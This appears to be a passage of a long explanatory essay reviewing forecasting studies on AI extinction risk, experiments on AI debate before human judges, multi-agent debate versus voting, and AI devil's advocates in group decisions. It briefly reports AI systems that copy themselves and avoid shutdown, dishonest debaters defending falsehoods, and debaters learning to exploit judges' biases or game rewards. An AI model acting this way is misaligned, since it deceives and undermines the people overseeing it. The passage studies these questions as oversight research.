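The AI experts and the superforecasters stayed far apart on the risk from AI, despite the hope, described in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead both groups to the same good predictions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

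Morris, who worked on the project, writes that the institute had expected people's views to converge, but that they disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, also reports that neither side materially changed the other's views.

The tournament was a flawed test of debate, though. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Some participants recalled that the two groups met only after months of work, when people were tired and the discussion was optional. Critics also suspected that many superforecasters had never properly heard the case for worrying about AI.

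### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

The institute designed its second project to answer these complaints. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of this group.

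The two groups argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics also read essays on the danger from AI, and most attended question sessions with experts on the subject. They therefore had more exposure to the opposing case than the worried group did.

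Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that left humanity tiny or destitute for a million years:

| | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The worried group's median forecast was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had responded to AI after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Only one of the six gave a reason that might easily have come from the discussion, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

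### What would change their minds

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their forecasts. For a crux to be useful, its answer has to be uncertain now but become clear well before 2100.

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI systems will be able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. If this happens, she will raise her forecast of a catastrophe to 28%; otherwise, she will lower it to 15.7%.

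Her numbers imply that such systems have a 49% chance of appearing by 2030 if a catastrophe is coming and a 31.5% chance if it isn't. Seeing them would therefore multiply her odds of a catastrophe by a likelihood ratio of 0.49 / 0.315, or about 1.56. Her starting odds of 1 to 4 would become 1.56 to 4, a probability of 28%.

The two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, have to average out to her present one:

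0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%

If Alice expected to be more worried on average after learning the answer, she should already be more worried. For the same reason, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a one in ten chance that they will ever raise it to 1%.

The groups came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned the best into forecasting questions, and these were some of the most informative:

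| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens (worried / sceptics) | Risk of catastrophe if it does (worried / sceptics) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
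| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% |

These figures are medians, so they don't show disagreement within a group. The first event would leave the worried group's median at 25%, but some members would be more alarmed by it, while others would be reassured that the tests had caught the problem.

The same question was the best crux for bringing the sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with Yael, who is worried and puts the risk at 22.9%, and Blake, a sceptic who puts it at 0.2%. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, Yael will go up to 30.5% and Blake will barely move, so their disagreement will grow. If evaluators don't find them, Yael will drop to 19.4% and the gap will shrink. Yael puts the chance of a positive finding at 31.5% and Blake puts it at 15%. At a compromise probability of 22%, learning the answer should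 narrow their 22.7-point gap by about one percentage point on average.

Even that point of agreement depends on Yael being wrong about the odds of a positive finding. If the odds are 31.5%, as she estimates, the average of her possible later forecasts equals her current one, so she should expect no convergence. The sides would move closer mainly because several quiet years reassured the worried group, rather than because new dangers alarmed the sceptics.

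Some popular topics were poor cruxes. Learning whether the US economy grows by at least 4% a year until 2030 would not change the median member's estimate of the risk in either group. Ten participants said that a year of more than 15% global growth before 2070 would raise their estimate, eight said it would lower it and four said neither. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was near.

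People may also be bad at predicting how events will change their forecasts. When the worried group spent ten minutes on a question about AI killing large numbers of people in two escalating incidents, the median member said this would raise the risk of catastrophe to 37%. When the group had about an hour to think about a similar question, the answer was 17%, below the group's starting forecast. Worried participants also often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but several then lowered their forecasts because of the policy response that spring.

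### Why two months of argument moved so little

Misunderstanding between the two sides probably doesn't explain why the debate failed. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and these lists closely matched the ones the other side gave for itself. Listing arguments is easier than understanding why someone finds them convincing, and a few participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them. But 80 hours is far more time than most decision-makers will give to an opponent's case.

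The choice of participants also made a large change unlikely. The sceptics had already spent months in the tournament and ended with estimates below 1%, so anyone the arguments could easily persuade was probably no longer among them. Even the small changes are hard to interpret because there was no comparison group that waited two months without debating. The project shows that debate barely changed the views of 22 people who held firm and opposite positions, but it is much weaker evidence about people who have not made up their minds.

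Another explanation is that neither side had anything new to tell the other. An argument that someone has already heard and weighed has a likelihood ratio of about 1, however well an opponent puts it. Consistent with this, news from outside the project seems to have changed people's minds more than anything said within it. But a lack of new evidence can explain only why the groups' estimates stayed apart, not why they differed 250-fold to begin with, when both groups could read the same research.

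Differences of outlook are the best explanation for that. The sceptics tended to think that a long chain of things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while many of the worried participants thought that a long chain of things would have to go right for it to survive. In an invented example, each chain consists of five independent events, each with a 50% chance of happening. The probability of extinction is then about 3% if extinction requires all five events, and about 97% if survival requires all five. The two estimates differ only because they treat different outcomes as the default.

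The groups also trusted different people. If the named safety researchers became much less worried, the typical worried participant would too, but the typical sceptic would not change at all. One sceptic said that these researchers thought very differently, so a change in their views was no reason to follow them. That attitude blocks one of the main ways debate could work, because a well-informed opponent's opinion is evidence only for someone who thinks the opponent reasons well.

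Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering account of the tournament. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future because nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. This is reasonable evidence that the group was biased, but it doesn't show that they were wrong about the danger, and nobody would soon prove the sceptics wrong about the distant future either.

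The debate did clarify that the two groups disagreed much more about timing than about long-run outcomes. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The worried group saw a 40% chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. But the median worried participant expected that by 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

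A researcher could sort such disputes further by the type of premise in question. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on arguments about AI risk in a popular podcast, separates premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. Forecasting questions are best suited to the factual premises, since their outcomes can't settle moral questions such as how much a small chance of extinction ought to matter.

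The two sides may have been closer on policy than their forecasts suggest. Several sceptics called their own estimates worryingly high, and one thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity warranted the same policies as a 25% chance. Even a 0.12% chance of eight billion people dying amounts to almost ten million expected deaths. Two people with very different probabilities can support the same precaution if both probabilities are high enough to justify it.

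### How the short-term forecasts have turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so by more:

| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
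|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio between 2 and 4 for each row. The four results are not independent, because language models improved faster than expected at everything at once. Multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress, therefore overstates the evidence. If the results amount to a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 3. Both figures are evidence only about how fast AI improves, not about whether it will kill anyone.

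The experts did worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. So the results don't show that experts forecast better in general or expect too much of every technology.

The institute also found that all the correlations between forecasters' short-term scores and their level of worry about the long term were close to zero. The scores are therefore not yet a reason to prefer either side's estimate of extinction risk. They are also a limited test, since individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

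More recent data suggest that events can bring forecasters closer together where debate did not. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* describes a repeated survey that uses a scale of technological impact on which electricity is level 8. Among the 264 people who answered both the first and eighth rounds, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap halved because the superforecasters' average rose more. However, closer agreement about impact may not mean closer agreement about risk, since a technology can have a huge impact without being dangerous, and the sceptics of 2023 already expected powerful AI.

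### When talking improves an estimate

Discussion has a better record on questions with known answers. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked a live audience of 5,180 people questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer. The average of the groups' answers was substantially more accurate than the average of the individual answers. Even the combined answers of four groups, or 20 people, were more accurate than the average of the thousands of answers people had given alone.

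This is surprising, because discussion can easily make a group's average guess less accurate. Suppose that a tower is 300 metres high and four people privately guess 200, 250, 320 and 430. Their average is exactly right. If the person who guessed 430 speaks first and the others each move halfway towards 430, the guesses become 315, 340, 375 and 430, and the average rises to 365. The average is now wrong, but the group's members will probably feel more certain because their guesses are closer together.

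Shared errors weaken an average quickly. If everyone's error has the same typical size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, then for n people:

error of the average = error of one person × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If 100 forecasters' errors are uncorrelated, the average of their forecasts has a tenth of one forecaster's typical error. If the correlation is 0.25, the average has about half of one forecaster's typical error, roughly the same as the average of four independent forecasters.

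Separate groups limit this damage. A loud person with a bad guess misleads only four others instead of the whole hall, and another group may err in the opposite direction. Within a group, someone who knows the height of a nearby building can show the others how to work out the answer. Discussion helps when people share facts and methods, or when those who know more have more influence, but it spreads errors when people listen to others because of their confidence or rank.

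When people make their first estimates alone, an organisation can also see whether the discussion changed anything. Both of the institute's projects collected such estimates. In the tournament, the median forecast scored much better than individuals typically did.

But averaging can't settle the dispute over AI. People who share an outlook probably make correlated errors, so neither 11 sceptics nor 11 worried researchers amount to 11 independent sources. The result also depends on the method of averaging. The simple average of the two final medians, 20% and 0.12%, is about 10%, while averaging the odds geometrically, as the institute did for Blake and Yael's crux, gives 1.7%. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, researchers could compare the results of such methods with the true height and keep the method that worked, but the true risk from AI is unknown.

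## AI systems that debate before a human judge

In experiments with AI debaters, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge reads the arguments and picks an answer. Unlike in the forecasters' debates about AI risk, the researchers already know the correct answer, though the judge usually doesn't.

In two recent experiments, people's answers became more accurate after they judged a debate between AI systems, but not, on average, after they talked with a single AI adviser. The gains were moderate, and the experiments used factual questions that only partly resemble an urgent judgement of danger.

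### Why a lie should be hard to defend

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Someone who can't check an answer may still be able to follow an argument about it between two equally capable systems. If training rewards each system for winning, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

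In one example, two AI systems called Alice and Bob advise someone on a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller might never have thought of the passport, but can easily judge the point once a debater raises it.

The method could also work for claims too big for the judge to check directly. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the prime numbers below a million. She has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If these add up to her total, at least one of them is false, and Bob says which. Alice has to split that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds she is making a false claim about a single number. The judge only has to add the counts and check whether one number is prime.

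Irving and colleagues prove that a judge who can only make quick checks could in principle settle a very large class of problems by judging a debate between perfect debaters. The proof assumes that the judge gets the final step right, which people may not do. In a first experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not fake any.

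### One debate from start to finish

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran debates about little-known facts in science and technology. One concerned US policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up because the idea wasn't viable. The procedure had five steps:

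1. The judge chose the statement that seemed right and rated his or her confidence from 0 to 100.
2. The researchers assigned one statement to each of two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic.
3. In each of three rounds, both copies wrote up to 100 words at the same time, so neither could answer the other until the next round.
4. The judge read the transcript.
5. The judge chose a statement again and gave a new confidence rating.

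The debater for the true statement cited Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976. The opposing debater argued that no reliable supersonic airliner had existed, and wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." This argument is persuasive if Concorde was a failure. A judge who remembers Concorde can dismiss it at once, but others have to decide which system to believe when both sound confident.

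Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose their own answers, even if they chose the same one. Most experimenters instead assign the answers, so that one debater always has to defend a falsehood. Assigning answers directly tests whether the true answer wins, but it doesn't show how often an AI system would choose to lie.

Studies usually compare debate with consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced. In consultancy, the judge questions a single AI adviser that argues for the wrong answer about half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be wrong just as often. Real advisers are usually right more often, so consultancy measures how well people resist a bad adviser more than how useful AI advice normally is.

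### Early results

In the early successes with human judges, the debaters had much more information than the judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. When AI models were the judges, they were more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants.

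Debate did not always help, even when the story was hidden from the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* notes that earlier experiments with only one or two turns found no significant improvement. Zachary Kenton and colleagues reported later in 2024 that when AI judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Debate may therefore help mainly by giving judges facts they lack.

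### Claims about COVID-19

People had no prior opinion about the science-fiction stories, unlike the strike cell in Kabul, which held a firm belief for most of a day. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a subject people already had strong views about. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They decided whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, so they again had information the judges lacked.

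| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised both groups' scores by about seven percentage points. Sceptics also improved by five points with a consultant, and the difference between their final scores with debate and with a consultant could easily be chance (p = 0.2). The evidence that debate is better than a single consultant therefore comes almost entirely from the mainstream judges.

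Debate and consultancy were about equally good at correcting these judges' mistakes. The published percentages imply that the judges corrected about 43% of their wrong answers after a debate and 42% after consultancy. But they abandoned only 13% of their right answers after a debate, compared with 36% after consultancy. When a consultant argued for a falsehood, mainstream judges who had been right kept their answer only 39.5% of the time. Sceptics did so 60.9% of the time, perhaps because they were less ready to trust an adviser who sounded authoritative.

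Debate also improved calibration. The judges' average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who stated 50% confidence every time would score 0.25, so the judges did slightly better than that after debate and much worse after consultancy.

These results come from 896 sessions with only 68 people. Each person judged many claims, and at least some of the statistical tests treat the sessions as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges, which were right 78.5% of the time when told to adopt a human-like persona and 69.8% of the time without one.

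### 507 judges and ten unfamiliar subjects

Carro and colleagues tested what happens when people have weaker opinions and the debaters have no special access to sources. They divided 507 people among five versions of the experiment, and each person judged a single debate or consultancy. About half began with a false belief about the general subject, such as that nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft. The results for people who judged alone were:

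| Version | Judges | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 people | 4 people |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 16 people | 18 people |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | Not comparable | Not comparable |

The improvement with debate is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.028). But the debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more wrong answers to correct. A starting gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five in groups this small.

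The last two columns can be used to estimate how much the head start mattered. Debate judges corrected 35% of their wrong answers and lost 11% of their right ones, while consultancy judges corrected 41% and lost 44%. If the consultancy group had also started at 41.3% and changed its answers at the same rates, its accuracy would have risen to about 47% instead of falling slightly. Debate would still have been about ten points ahead, but the difference between the two groups' changes in accuracy would have been roughly half the 19 points observed.

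As with the mainstream judges of COVID-19 claims, debate helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. This is useful for a team whose first judgement is usually sound. The pilot experiment couldn't show how often disagreement leads a group to abandon a good decision, but in this study only four of the 38 judges who were right at the start changed their minds.

The evidence that the benefit carries over to related questions is much weaker. Some judges read the debate about the 1970s ban and then answered a different question about supersonic aircraft, and 58.4% were right. This is close to the 57.6% for judges who answered the original question, so Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers. But they did not ask anyone the second question without a debate, and their test against the 50% expected from guessing gave p = 1.0 after correction for many tests, or about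 0.14 without it. The data are compatible with either a real carry-over or none.

Confidence rose in both main groups, from 58 to 68 after debate and from 57 to 73 after consultancy. People who talked to a single adviser became much surer but no more accurate. After a debate, highly confident judges were right more often. In a pooled sample of judges who had read debates, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more. A team could accept the confident verdicts and check the rest, but one in four of the confident verdicts would still be wrong.

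### Panels of judges

Several judges might do better than one. Carro and colleagues formed 72 artificial panels of three from people who had read the same debate. By majority vote, 43.1% of the panels were correct before the debate and 62.5% after it. With more weight given to confident judges, the share rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest score of any method with human judges. After the debate, weighting got only two more panels right than majority vote did, so the difference may be luck.

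Majority voting can explain why the panels gained 19 points when their individual members gained only 13. If each of three independent judges is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p²(3 − 2p). This gives 43% for p = 45% and 62% for p = 58%, so the panel gains 19 points without any further improvement in anyone's reasoning. Voting also makes a panel less accurate than its members if they are wrong more often than they are right.

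Judges did not become more accurate after discussing the debate transcript in groups of two to four. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. They had all read the same arguments, so they had few new facts to share, unlike the members of a hidden-profile group.

### AI judges

An organisation could run thousands of debates if AI systems could judge them as well as people do. In the same experiment, AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

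The stronger models probably knew most of the facts already, so a debate added little and could confuse them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) covers tasks such as coding, where the judge sees both the problem and the proposed answer. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the paper, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at recognising right answers.

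AI judges on panels tended to conform to the majority. The researchers gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 opposing beliefs and had them deliberate in groups of three. Judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. Minority judges who were right did so somewhat more often than those who were wrong. Deliberation improved the results of seven-judge panels that mixed different models from 58% to 64%. These panels also had varied personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

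### Why AI systems may gain little by talking to each other

Another arrangement has no judge at all. Several AI systems answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and finally vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared this with a vote taken before any discussion. They used five copies of a model and averaged the results over seven tests:

| Model | One copy alone | Five copies vote | Five copies debate, then vote (best version) |
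|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 77% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62% | 72% | 70% |

Debate was more accurate than a single copy of the model, but voting without debate was more accurate still. The largest difference was in arithmetic, where the Qwen model scored 99% with voting and 67% after five rounds of debate in which every copy saw all the others' answers.

The explanation uses a martingale, which is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's winnings in a fair game. An AI system's belief can be pictured as a box with six white balls for the right answer and four black balls for a wrong one. The system answers by drawing a ball, so it is right 60% of the time. A second system with an identical box announces its answer, and the first adds a ball of that colour to its own box.

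There is a 60% chance that the new ball is white, which raises the share of white balls to 7/11, or 63.6%. There is a 40% chance that it is black, which lowers the share to 6/11, or 54.5%. The average is

0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

so the system should expect to be exactly as accurate after hearing its colleague as before. More rounds do not change this. Choi and colleagues prove the general result for systems whose neighbours are, on average, as likely to be right as they are.

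A vote makes use of the differences between AI systems. If five independent systems are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. If they first talk until they all give the same answer, and each is still right 60% of the time, their answers are no longer independent and the majority is right only 60% of the time.

The weak point of the argument is that the systems in this model count answers and ignore reasons. A debate is supposed to help because a good reason is more convincing than a bad one. If a right answer adds two white balls and a wrong one still adds one black ball, the expected share of white balls rises to 61.8%. Several replies build on this idea:

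- *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that accuracy should rise if the systems state their confidence and are more confident when they are right. Starting with more varied answers also helps, because it raises the chance that one of them is right.
- *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) finds a similar upward drift if training teaches systems to criticise answers well.
- *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that one small model, Qwen3-4B, gained steadily over voting while an older one, Qwen2.5-3B, barely gained.
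- *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) sets the martingale result beside a theorem by Hu and colleagues that gives conditions under which debate beats a majority vote.

These results are compatible with the martingale proof, since each changes one of its assumptions. The practical question is then whether the systems can recognise a good argument. Choi and colleagues themselves improved debate by making systems favour the majority's answer, but these versions still scored slightly below a plain vote on average.

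### Judges who fall for rhetoric

If the wrong answers rather than the right ones add two balls, because they sound better, the expected share of white balls falls to 58.2%. A human judge who responds to style would give a dishonest debater the same advantage.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story and chose between the real culprit and an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as extra length, jargon, a logical fallacy or an early claim meant to anchor the judge. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. A side that would otherwise win half its debates would win about 59% if it used a trick and about 41% if its opponent did.

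This is good evidence that rhetoric can sway judges even when an opponent can reply. The experiment may exaggerate the effect of a typical trick, because the researchers kept only debates in which the trick changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. They also instructed the debaters to use the tricks, so the experiment doesn't show that AI systems would learn them on their own.

Overall, the judges did little better than chance. They were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. But the honest side always spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, so the stories in which it spoke first may have been easier.

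Only 30% of people who read a manipulated debate could say which side had used a trick, and those who could were less likely to vote for that side. People who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. They may already have been better at solving such cases, but a checklist that tells judges to look at the physical evidence first would be easy to test. Other experimenters already limit the number of words and have both sides write at the same time, which should reduce the effects of length and order.

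A judge's consistent errors are more dangerous than random ones because a debater can learn to exploit them. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues in which such errors let dishonest debaters win. They also cite experiments by Wells and colleagues in which debaters trained against a weak AI judge learned to manipulate it even as accuracy in mathematics improved. But another study they cite, by Kenton and colleagues, found in 2026 that training by debate made models less likely to game their rewards than a standard method did. Varied panels of judges might help, since a trick that works on one judge may fail on another.

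### From factual questions to urgent danger

Verdicts that are right 70% of the time, as in the COVID-19 experiment, are useful but not decisive. Suppose again that 10% of the vehicles a team judges hostile are really civilian, and that a debate judge correctly identifies each kind 70% of the time. A verdict of "civilian" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, and raises the chance that the vehicle is civilian from 10% to about 21%. At the 57.6% accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiment, the chance rises only to about 13%.

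There would sometimes be time for a debate. The COVID-19 sessions took about 11 minutes on average, so the Kabul strike cell could have held one about the unidentified building at any time during the morning. Irving and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether time pressure makes people more likely to judge arguments by what they already believe. The human judges in the experiments were not under the pressure of an imminent attack.

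A bigger difference is that the experiments used questions with a right answer, which the debaters often had the means to find. Irving and colleagues observe that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. Nobody could show what was in Ahmadi's jugs, so two AI debaters could have argued equally fluently that they held water or explosives. Minab was closer to the experiments, because a debater could have settled the question with a recent image of the school. But if both debaters had worked only from the military's outdated database, neither would have known the school was there.

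Danger tends to show in many weak signs, whereas a debate of this kind narrows down to one disputed point. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how strongly each sign supports their case, so that an opponent can attack an exaggeration. They admit, however, that people find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. Stating the strength of each sign would have suited the strike cell, whose mistake was to give each small sign too much weight.

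Every human judge in these experiments had to choose between two answers, one of which was true. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it, but none of these experiments let judges choose "we don't know" as an answer. On the morning of the Kabul strike, that may have been the strike cell's best answer to the question of what the building was.

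## AI as the devil's advocate in a human group

An AI devil's advocate joins a group of people who are about to make a decision and argues against the answer they favour or against another AI system's advice. Unlike AI systems that debate each other before a judge, it usually has no AI opponent that can correct it.

Using AI as the devil's advocate is attractive because people find the role hard. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people in the role struggled to argue for things they did not believe, and so made superficial points. An AI system has no career to damage and can keep objecting for as long as needed. Groups with an AI objector have done better in some experiments, but there is little evidence that it helps them catch another AI system's mistakes.

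### Arguing with an AI adviser

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had groups of three strangers predict online whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each of eight defendants, members read a short profile and predicted alone. They then saw the prediction of an AI model called RiskComp, discussed the case in a chat and voted again, and the majority's answer became the group's.

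The researchers trained RiskComp on real court records but left out Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult crimes. In the experiment, its predictions were correct for 37.5% of those defendants and 62.5% of the others. Participants had little chance to notice this weakness, because they practised on cases in which RiskComp was right 75% of the time and every Black defendant had a long record.

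The advocate was GPT-3.5, an early language model from OpenAI. In some groups it argued against RiskComp's prediction, and in others against whatever most members had first predicted. It either asked three short questions at the start or took part throughout, replying whenever someone defended the position it had to attack. The experiment had 350 participants in 120 groups, 24 of which had no advocate. The results for the other 96, compared with those 24, were:

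| The advocate argued against | Questions at the start only | Replies throughout |
|---|---|---|
| RiskComp | Slightly more use of correct advice (p = 0.06) | Higher accuracy (p = 0.047) |
| The group's majority | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The gain in accuracy was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about seven percentage points for right-or-wrong answers. The evidence for this gain is weak, because Chiang and colleagues compared four versions of the advocate with no advocate, and a simple correction for four comparisons raises the p-value from 0.047 to about 0.19.

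More worryingly, none of the versions significantly changed how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong. The gain came mainly from the kinds of defendant in RiskComp's training data, not from the kind it handled badly. The advocate asked one group, "Is the RiskComp model biased against Black defendants?" This was the right question, but nobody could answer it because neither the advocate nor the group had information about how the researchers had trained RiskComp. A red team in Kabul that asked about the aid office might have had the same problem.

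Members who worked with the most effective advocate had the lowest opinion of their own performance. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful, at 3.8 out of 5 compared with 4.4 in groups without an advocate. Their discussions were about 200 words longer, and the extra argument may have made them uncomfortable even though it helped. Some people stopped answering when an advocate kept repeating itself.

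### Agreement that looks like accuracy

Two of the same researchers later tested a much stronger model in a different role. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile task in which they had to choose the best of three candidates for a university job. Each member saw six ratings per candidate, including two that no other member saw. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings.

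In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and decided when to send a message. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or play devil's advocate if the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. It had no access to the ratings or the right answer. Its messages went to the whole group in some groups and privately to each member in others.

Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. By that standard, 32.6% of unaided groups were correct, compared with 56.5% in both AI conditions. This is a large and statistically solid difference. But the odds ratios they report for unanimous votes make it possible to work out how many groups agreed on a wrong candidate:

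| | No AI | Private messages | Shared messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chose the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| All chose the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Members voted differently | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Among groups that agreed, 65% were right without AI and 69% with it. The AI therefore helped mainly by getting more groups to agree, and hardly changed how often an agreement was right. More agreement is still useful for a hiring committee, which has to choose someone, but it is less reassuring in a team judging a danger. A split vote is a sign to the commander that the evidence is doubtful, and the AI made split votes much rarer.

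The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the devil's advocate, because the same groups received summaries and prompts. Members began with information that pointed to different candidates, so they had no shared mistake for an advocate to challenge. The prompts may have mattered more. Groups with the shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without one.

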